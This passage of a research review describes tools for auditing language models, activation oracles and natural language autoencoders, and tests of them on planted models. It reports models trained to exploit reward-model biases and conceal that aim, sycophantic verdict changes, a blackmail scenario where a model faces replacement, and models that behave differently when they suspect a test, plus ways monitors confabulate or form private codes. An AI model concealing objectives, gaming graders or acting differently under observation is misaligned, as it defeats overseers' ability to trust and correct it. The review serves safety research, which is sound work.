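In one test, Qwen3 received either a complete puzzle or a version with information missing, such as a swimming pool's length and width. Its reasoning in both cases included neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". The researchers gave the oracle activations from identical phrases in the two versions and asked it about missing information. It gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It also reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete puzzles. The oracle therefore seems to respond to the words rather than the model's internal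 state. However, a model can work on an incomplete puzzle without noticing the gap, and the activations from a short neutral phrase may contain little trace of it.

Another test measured whether the oracle could detect sycophancy. The researchers chose moral disputes in which Qwen3 changed its verdict when the user hinted at a preference, and then justified the new verdict without mentioning the hint. The oracle's AUC, the chance that it scores a random sycophantic case higher than a random honest one, was 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.

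Bauer and colleagues, who got 0.83 on a similar test, attribute poor results like this one largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "no". That is a poor explanation here unless the trial calculated its AUC from yes-or-no answers, because this tendency does not lower an AUC based on graded scores. The small sample may matter more. With ten prompts of each kind, the sampling error is about 0.13 if each prompt supplies one score, so 0.60 is consistent with either guessing or a fairly good detector.

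The oracle did worst on arithmetic. Before Qwen3 began answering each problem, the researchers asked the oracle what the answer would be. It gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. The researchers caution that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's possible replies, but they did not check this rigorously.

The clearest case of an oracle using its own knowledge involved censorship. Qwen3 has learned facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, but it refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The oracle revealed such facts, but it did so at least as readily without activations, and an ordinary copy of Qwen3 given the transcript did about as well. The oracle is a finetuned copy of Qwen3, and the finetuning seems to have loosened the censorship. Its answers were true, but there is no evidence that it found them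 in the activations. This test used only three prompts.

### Signs that oracles do read activations

The same trial found some evidence in the oracles' favour. The researchers added a direction for pirates to Qwen3's activations at various strengths. At a strength of 1.0, the model wrote only a string of 4s. At 0.15, its text was almost identical to normal, and a language model that read the text noticed no change, but the oracle did. Input recovery can't explain this, because the text held no visible clue.

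Multiple choice also helped. When the researchers asked why Qwen3 was about to revise its reasoning and supplied four options, the oracle chose correctly on 10 of 15 questions, compared with 7 for a language model that saw only the text at that point. With open questions, only about 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific, and a language model could also work out about half of those from the preceding text.

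The researchers then edited Qwen3's earlier reasoning but kept the words at the revision point the same. In one case, they changed the method for checking 17 × 23 = 391 from using an algebraic identity to checking the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared just before the activations it received. In 15 such edits, whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, the new answer repeated a nearby keyword.

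These tests may have given the oracle too few activations. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle for Qwen3-8B to explain upcoming revisions and graded its answers out of 5. It averaged 1.26 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text. The trial's researchers regard their results as a setback for using current oracles as general safety tools, but think the problems can be fixed.

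The secret-word game gives stronger evidence that oracles use activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on models that each hid one of 20 words. The hidden word never appears in the text, so an oracle could not find it by recovering the text. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for every word and be right at most one time in 20. The four oracles were right between 22% and 43% of the time when answering in free text, so they must have used information from the activations.

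### Whether an oracle can tell when it is right

Torrielli and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an auditor could tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They compared five ways to produce a confidence score, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

The simplest method is to prompt the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In one example, an oracle's rating was 100% both when it correctly named "blue" and when it gave a wrong answer. A more useful method is to take the share of 20 replies that give the same answer. The share was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. The filter that Bauer and colleagues used also relied on agreement. If the auditor has a list of the 20 possible words, they can skip free text and compare the probabilities that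 the oracle gives to each word.

In the table, AUC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one.

| Oracle for | Correct in free text | Correct with word list | AUC, stated number | AUC, agreement | AUC, word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
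| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence numbers the oracles stated were useless for all four. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. But the oracles did carry information about their own uncertainty. The AUC rose to between 0.64 and 0.81 when the researchers compared the probabilities of five fixed replies, from "very low" to "very high", instead of letting the oracle write a number.

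The word list improved both accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores. When the oracles answered in free text, almost all their wrong answers named none of the 20 words. They wrote "secret" or "password" instead, often echoing the question. These generic replies took probability away from the right word, and the list ruled them out. With the list, at least 90% of the answers in the more confident half were correct.

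An auditor who suspects a hidden objective has no such list. The auditor could write down 20 worrying aims, but this method always returns one of the options, even if the real aim is missing or the model has no hidden objective. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that such an auditor rank free-text answers by agreement or probability and check the top ones by hand.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score would not show where an answer came from. The activations may also contain the information when the oracle gives no confident answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* showed that a finetuned oracle can fail to name a concept that a probe still finds.

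### How much the original activations add

Even when a monitor uses activations, it may not need the ones that produced the behaviour. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much those activations help in four Qwen and Gemma models. Each model judged a moral dispute after a hint from the user. A monitor then predicted whether the verdict would have been different without the hint. The monitor was a small add-on to the model's weights that switched on only after the verdict, so it could use all the model's earlier computations but not change them.

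The researchers trained other monitors on replays that altered those computations. Some replays kept every word but packed the conversation into a single message or added a system prompt, while others paraphrased the dispute. Every monitor predicted what the model had done in the original run. Monitors trained on the original activations scored AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and those trained on word-for-word replays scored 0.95 to 0.97. The original activations never beat the best replay by more than 0.014. Their advantage was often larger in disputes where the paraphrase changed whether the hint had made a difference. In those disputes, the text predicts behaviour poorly.

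This small advantage suggests that a monitor's high score is weak evidence that it detected what happened in one particular run. It isn't evidence against using decoders to find objectives in a model's weights, because the replays ran on the same model and any such objective would have been present in them too.

Monitors that only read the transcript can also perform about as well as decoders. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared several ways of overseeing Qwen3.6-27B on five tests, including the detection of lies and of cheating on coding tasks. An activation oracle averaged an AUC of 0.80, and a much larger outside model that read the transcript averaged 0.83. The best result, 0.91, came from an "observer", which the researchers made by training Qwen itself to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role.

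The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations, which may explain its success. Two larger outside models trained on the same questions scored only 0.68 and 0.65. But sharing weights probably helps less than this gap suggests, because both models did worse than the outside monitor without that training. The researchers leave open whether the observer reads internal states or has learned to predict how Qwen behaves. They also did not test the observer on models with planted objectives.

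### Four controls for an audit

Suppose researchers train 50 copies of an airline assistant to promote vouchers, leave another 50 without that aim, and find that an oracle reports the aim for 45 of the first 50. Four controls would help them find out where those reports came from.

A text-only control gives the transcripts and the same question to a capable model without the activations. If it also identifies 45 of the 50, the aim can be inferred from the replies alone. The model must be capable because text can reveal even properties defined by a model's activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. On one set of these labels, simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models, whose success others had taken as evidence of introspection.

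The strictest comparison trains the reader on the same questions as the oracle. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project and found that the two performed similarly, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If it held up, an oracle could still show what a particular activation contains, but it would be no better than the reader at catching misbehaviour.

In a no-activation control, the oracle gets only the question. It can't tell the 100 assistants apart, so it gives its default answer. If that answer is "vouchers", the researchers should expect the oracle to wrongly flag many of the 50 innocent assistants too. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends making this check standard.

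The researchers can rule out input recovery more directly by keeping the text the same and varying the state. They can have both kinds of assistant process an identical transcript and give the oracle the activations from each. An oracle that only recovers the text will give the same answer for both.

The idea has a precedent in a contest for solutions to the vault problem. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals based on pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator would give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary. Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could vary its answers without making them true, by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose any story that fits the video. This objection applies to a training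 reward when nobody knows the truth. In a test on planted models, researchers know the truth, and random yes-or-no answers would be right only half the time.

A mismatched-knowledge control uses aims that the oracle would not guess. Anyone might guess that an airline's assistant promotes vouchers, so researchers should also plant the opposite aim, steering customers towards refunds at the airline's expense. They should build the oracle from a model that has neither aim. If the oracle relies on general knowledge about airlines, it will still report that the assistant promotes vouchers, much as the decoders in PersonaQA kept giving the attributes that fitted the names. Researchers can also reverse the test by training an aim into the oracle and checking whether it wrongly attributes that aim to assistants without it.

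An auditor can run the text-only and no-activation controls on a model whose aims are unknown. The matched-text control requires a comparison model, such as an earlier version without the suspected aim. The mismatched-knowledge control is harder to set up because researchers have to know what the subject model has learned, so the auditor would have to rely on results from planted models.

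## Natural language autoencoders and a model with a hidden objective

An activation oracle answers questions, so an auditor's wording can suggest the answer. If the auditor asks whether an airline's assistant is trying to sell vouchers, the oracle can answer "yes" from the question alone. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a specific question, so it has no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 and used it to investigate a model that researchers had trained to pursue and conceal an objective. Of the tests on models with planted objectives, that audit comes closest to showing whether a decoder can name an objective that exists only in a model's weights.

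### From an activation to words and back

An autoencoder compresses data and then rebuilds it from the compressed version, which here is English text. One model, the activation verbalizer, takes a single activation and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. Another, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the subject model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, so its activations at that layer are already in roughly the right format.

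If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

averaged over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each one. The researchers rescale every activation to the same length, so a description gains nothing by conveying how strong the activation was. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

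$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\big]},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement because its output is a series of separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. Suppose "a customer asks about a refund" gives an error of 0.5, and "the assistant is steering a customer toward a voucher" gives 0.3. The verbalizer will then mention the voucher more often.

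When the researchers began with plain copies of the subject model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs its text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. They therefore train both models on summaries first. To make the summaries, they cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raises the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from its earlier style.

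Claude never sees the activations, so its summaries are guesses, based on the text, about what a model might be computing. The verbalizer therefore begins its training by learning a form of input recovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. Reinforcement learning corrects a bad guess only if the correction helps rebuild the activation.

### What the target rewards

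Unlike a decoder trained on upcoming text, a verbalizer is rewarded for reporting information that never affects the output, as long as that information distinguishes the activation from others.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned others. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

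Since the Russian eventually appeared in the reply, a decoder trained on text far enough ahead might have detected it too. The choice of training target matters more for information that never appears in the output, such as the reason for a behaviour.

Training on reconstruction can still miss faint signals. An autoencoder that explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance leaves 20 to 40 percent unexplained, which is more than enough for an objective to go undetected.

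Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and tested them during training. All the test scores rose over the first 100 rounds. By round 500, the reconstructions were still improving, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the activation had replaced details useful to an auditor.

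### A model trained to exploit its graders

Marks and colleagues planted the hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. The objective concerns reward models, which score a chat model's replies during training. Developers train a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, then train the chat model to get high scores from it. Reward models make mistakes, which a chat model can learn to exploit.

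The researchers first trained Haiku on text that included fake documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, ranging from harmless ones, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, to ones that could hurt people, such as avoiding advising users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

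Leaving five biases out of that second stage lets researchers tell a general aim from 47 separate habits, because a model with only the habits would not be expected to act on the other five. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) followed a similar procedure with Llama 3.3 70B and also held back five biases. Training on the other biases made the model act more often on the five it was not trained on too, so it had probably learned something like an aim.

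A model that pursues high scores should also avoid admitting to flaws caused by training, because one of the fictional biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to replies that do so. Before its concealment training, the Llama version explained its odd habits when asked and even mentioned the Oxford study. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even to a questioner who already knew the secret.

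In the original auditing game, four human teams tried to work out the Haiku model's objective. AI agents later played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Winning depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data.

The interpretability tools may have worked mainly as another way to search the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on that data, but not with one trained on data that lacked the Oxford documents. In a real audit, the training data may contain no documents that reveal the hidden objective.

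### The new audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that contained none of the Oxford documents. For the auditor, they used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the game. The agent could talk to the model with the hidden objective and, depending on the condition, could also read descriptions of activations, inspect the sparse autoencoder's features or search the training data. To win, it had to do more than list odd behaviours; it had to show that the model knew these behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models.

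Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with no access to training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions for the reply and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

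The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the chocolate to the other behaviours. A sparse autoencoder has only the features it learned in training, and it is unlikely to learn one for an invented study from generic text. A verbalizer, however, can describe an unfamiliar idea by combining familiar words.

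That may understate what sparse autoencoders can detect. In the Llama version, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature in a standard sparse autoencoder that was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it read the Oxford documents. But on ordinary text the feature mostly responded to chemistry and technology, so an auditor would not have learned much from its label. The researchers were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team win the game.

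The natural language autoencoder was less useful to agents that could search the right data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, often found those documents almost at once, and the autoencoder's descriptions did not help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. The descriptions raised these agents' win rate. They helped mainly by linking odd behaviours to a cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

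A win rate of 12% is low for a single investigation, but auditors can run many. With ten independent runs, the chance of at least one win is $1-0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. At a win rate of 3%, it is about 26%. Repeated runs help only if someone can tell the right report from the wrong ones. The earlier agents sometimes did this when they combined their findings.

The grading may have favoured the new tool slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using an earlier rubric, to which the researchers added a clause crediting evidence from inside the model because they thought the original gave it too little credit. The change is reasonable, since a correct report shouldn't fail because of where its evidence came from, but it gives credit for the kind of phrase a verbalizer produces.

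A bigger concern is that the model with the planted objective had been trained on documents describing reward-model biases, so it had a concept for its own behaviour that was easy to put into English. An airline assistant that learned to promote vouchers because they earned it higher scores might never have been trained on a description of that behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related worry that some information in activations may be impossible for a model to put into words.

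Methods that use only text could also reveal information about the Haiku model's hidden objective. Marks and colleagues asked the model to continue passages that described an AI assistant in the third person, and 11.4% of the samples revealed information about reward-model biases. At that rate, 20 samples have about a 91% chance of including at least one that does. The same method failed on the Llama version after its concealment training, so an auditor couldn't rely on it.

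### The layer that contained the answer

The descriptions that named the objective came from a layer just before the model's midpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose that layer because earlier work on the same planted model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. They also trained autoencoders on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Descriptions from that layer often mentioned particular biases, but not reward models. An auditor who had only those descriptions might have learned that the model favours chocolate in recipes, but not why.

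The researchers trained their main autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 two-thirds of the way through each model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists the public autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B at roughly the same depth, layer 53 of 80. An auditor using this depth on the planted model would probably have missed the root objective. The audit's success therefore depended partly on an earlier investigation by people who knew the objective.

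One possible explanation is that the model uses the general idea of reward-model bias to choose a behaviour, and its later layers carry only the chosen behaviour. If so, the reason for a behaviour may be readable only for a short stretch of the computation.

Reading several layers at once might help. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that each hid a secret word. For six of the words, an autoencoder trained on layer 24 found the word more reliably when they gave it activations from earlier layers instead. They then built one that takes in layers 8 to 35 but rebuilds only layer 24. It found those six words more often and did about as well or better on most other tests. But the loss still depends only on layer 24, so training rewards the verbalizer for reporting information from other layers only when it helps to rebuild that one.

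The choice of token also matters. In the planted model, phrases about reward-model bias appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Bazzani and Mossing found secret words most often at the same point, and averaging activations over a longer stretch of text made the words harder to find. When the model had invented a missing record, averaging made the invention easier to detect, because the signs of it were spread over the whole false passage.

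An auditor who doesn't know which activations to examine can't practically examine them all. A 10,000-token conversation with an 80-layer model produces 800,000 activations, and describing each in about 500 tokens would take 400 million tokens. The auditor would also need an autoencoder for each layer, or one that accepts activations from several layers. To train one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

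### A verbalizer copied from the planted model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both halves of the autoencoder as copies of the planted model, much as an auditor of a finished commercial model would. The generic training text did not mention the Oxford study, but the planted model had already learned about it, so the copies' weights contained that information. Some descriptions named the study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The researchers think training the autoencoder brought out this information.

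If the verbalizer supplied the answer from its own weights, the description isn't evidence that the model was using the idea of reward-model bias when it wrote the recipe.

The layer effect suggests that the mentions of reward models depended partly on the activations. If the later-layer verbalizer also started as a copy of the planted model, its weights held the same knowledge, yet its output did not mention reward models. The activations near the midpoint probably contained at least a cue, and the verbalizer may have added details such as the name of the university.

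A more direct check would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a recipe. Researchers could also use a verbalizer copied from the ordinary model to describe activations from the model with the planted objective.

That reverse test has worked for secret words. Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoders started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had no secret word, and could still find words hidden by finetuned versions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the word-hiding models, had a verbalizer describe the difference, and recovered the word for most of the models. An objective is harder to express than a word, but a public test is possible because the Llama version of the model with the planted objective and an autoencoder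 for the ordinary Llama are both available. The main drawback is the layer that the autoencoder uses.

Copying the verbalizer from the planted model could also have kept it from naming the objective, since activation oracles trained from a model that hides a word can inherit its tendency not to name the word. The verbalizer named the objective anyway, possibly because reinforcement learning rewards any words that help rebuild the activation, including words the planted model had learned to avoid.

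### True themes and false details

Verbalizers often confabulate. For one prompt about a man and a carrot, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the prompt did not contain. An auditor can catch this kind of error by checking the description against the text. To measure how common these errors are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and judge each one. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training.

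Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, which were right more often than claims about specific details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the topic right but named a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. For example, if 30% of claims are true, and 60% of the true ones recur but only 20% of the false ones do, then a recurring claim has a 56% chance of being true. That is a useful improvement on 30%, but an auditor who trusted every recurring claim would still be wrong almost half the time.

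Neighbouring activations also share much of their information, so an error about one can easily recur for the next. A verbalizer that had learned about the Oxford study from the planted model might also mention it repeatedly, whether or not the activations were related to it.

These tests cover only claims about the text. Nobody can check a claim about the model's own aims against the transcript, so it is unclear whether the same rules apply. If they do, an auditor should take "something about how graders score replies" more seriously than the name of a particular study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming any finding by independent methods, and in some cases they used an edited description to change the model's behaviour.

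Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. In the last 50 rounds of training, Claude Opus 4.8 checked the descriptions against the text and scored them. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but the descriptions became somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also instructed Claude to ignore claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, so the reward did not directly improve the claims that matter most to an auditor.

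### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about the activation, just as a seat number can identify a passenger on a plane without describing them.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a public autoencoder, with the reconstructor as the judge. Descriptions of the right activation beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a version of the same description with one claim made false, the original won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is compatible with guessing. The test also assumed that the original descriptions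 were true. If a claim was already false before it was altered, the comparison was between two false claims, which would pull the result toward 50%.

Two accounts of a hidden objective may differ by a single claim. For example, "the assistant recommends the voucher because it suits the customer" and "the assistant recommends the voucher because it suits the airline" differ only in the last word, so a reconstructor may do about equally well with either.

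In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction. The study used a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and a similarity score $r$, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The descriptions averaged 0.84. Dingeto then took 1,517 specific claims, changed each one on its own and measured the drop,

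$$\Delta r = r(\text{original description}) - r(\text{description with one claim changed}).$$

The drop exceeded 0.05 for only 2.1% of the claims. Thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10 gave 4.2% and 1.6%.

These figures are lower bounds, because the method misses some information that the activations contain. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it succeeded only 28% of the time. If it missed claims in the audit at the same rate, the share that mattered would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%, which is still small.

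The score depended on the overall subject instead. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of it, while blanking out the content words left only 4%. Dingeto also found that probes could recover few of the specific facts from the activations, so many of those facts were probably not there. This helps explain why verbalizers confabulate. Their training rewards them for getting the subject right and usually doesn't penalize wrong details when the activation doesn't settle them.

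### Private codes

False claims can also help the reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes "market" whenever an activation indicates a forest, and the reconstructor learns to turn "market" back into a forest activation. The loss will be low, so training won't push either model to change, even though the description will mislead anyone who reads it.

Dingeto looked for such codes with small models trained on stories made from templates, so the true content is always known. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, and later an activity and something the character finds. The activation comes from a point before the last two appear, so it can't contain them. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The verbalizer described Mia as being at a market with a mirror, and later painting and finding a shell. The reconstruction still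 scored 0.94.

| Word in the description | Word in the story | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. The activation contained no information about juggling, so the verbalizer was apparently using the activity's place in the sentence to pass on other information.

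Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of the standard training method. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with a separately trained one. In the parts of the description that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but true claims that had affected the score still did.

It is unclear whether autoencoders for large models develop such codes. The sandbox models were tiny and followed a fixed template, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from readable summaries and penalise drift. They found that paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. Denamganaï likewise found that rewording a description with another model had little effect.

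These checks can rule out codes that depend on the exact wording, but not codes that depend on a false meaning. A reconstructor that decodes "market" as a forest could decode the French word for "market" the same way. A separately trained reconstructor is a better test. Some indirect evidence suggests that codes are not widespread in the larger systems. Deleting true claims from the Opus 4.6 descriptions hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and in the Qwen autoencoder few specific claims affected the score at all.

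Dingeto proposes changing the subject model by training extra probes alongside it to keep chosen information easy to read. In the sandbox, this made the descriptions of that information accurate and eliminated the codes. But developers have to choose the information in advance, and the method ensures only that the model stores it, not that the model uses it.

If a model has a hidden objective, the summaries used at the start of training could introduce a misleading convention. If Claude reads a conversation in which an assistant quietly promotes vouchers, it may well summarise the assistant as giving helpful advice. The reconstructor would then learn to turn "helpful advice" into the activation of an assistant steering a customer. Later training would not penalise the phrase as long as the reconstruction was good. Only about 5% of the text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used came from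 transcripts of earlier Claude models, so such cases were probably rare in their training. They would be more common if an autoencoder were trained mainly on the suspect model's conversations.

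## Unspoken beliefs about tests and graders

Researchers could check the audits of the Haiku model because they had planted its objective. They can't check an audit this way when a model comes to suspect, without being trained to, that a conversation is a safety test. This suspicion is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave better than it would in real use.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". A low count may mean that the model rarely suspects a test, or that it rarely writes its suspicions down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a conversation, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with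 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought the subject up unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Newer models don't always mention tests less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions them significantly more often than earlier models.

### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers have no label for what a model believed while it was answering. Asking it afterwards may prompt it to work out something it had not noticed, and it may not answer honestly. Researchers also cannot reliably infer the belief from the source of the prompt, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for ordinary homework, and real users sometimes set traps.

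Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the signs of awareness that their natural language autoencoder found rose and fell when they changed conditions that should affect the belief. They picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's replies in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each token. A grading model then flagged the transcript if at least one description presented the situation as a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

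The researchers first compared tests with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated 4% as a rough noise floor. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

The noise floor is uncertain because 2 false alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% may therefore not differ from real use. The two false alarms also show that the method can report that a model believes it is being tested when the conversation is only about tests.

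Next, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a similar prompt that did not, and steered the model along that direction. On all six evaluations, adding the direction produced more signs of awareness and subtracting it produced fewer. This shows that the verbalizer can detect test-related content in activations, much as Huang and colleagues' decoder could name injected concepts. It is weaker evidence that such content amounts to a belief when it appears without steering.

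Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. On all 11, signs of awareness were as common as before or less common, though several of the differences were within the noise. However, rewriting a prompt also removes clues that any reader could use to recognize a test. A verbalizer that recovered some of the text and judged how test-like it looked would produce the same pattern. Researchers could check for this by giving another model the text around each of the 50 tokens and seeing whether it flags the same transcripts.

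Taken together, the three results suggest that the method probably responds to something related to evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

### Where the tool found less than the model said

In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but a description referred to a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

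Across this evaluation, though, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model stated it. Sampling explains part of the shortfall, because the replies run to thousands of tokens and the remark about a test takes up only a few. If 20 tokens of a 4,000-token reply express the suspicion, a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them only about 22% of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention a test either.

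Secret words are much easier to catch than a passing suspicion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions named a planted word at 14% to 27% of positions. If positions were independent, a sample of 50 positions would almost never miss the word. A tool that does well on secret words could therefore still miss a suspicion.

### A planted model that marks its own suspicions

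Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing label. In November 2026, they described a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test.

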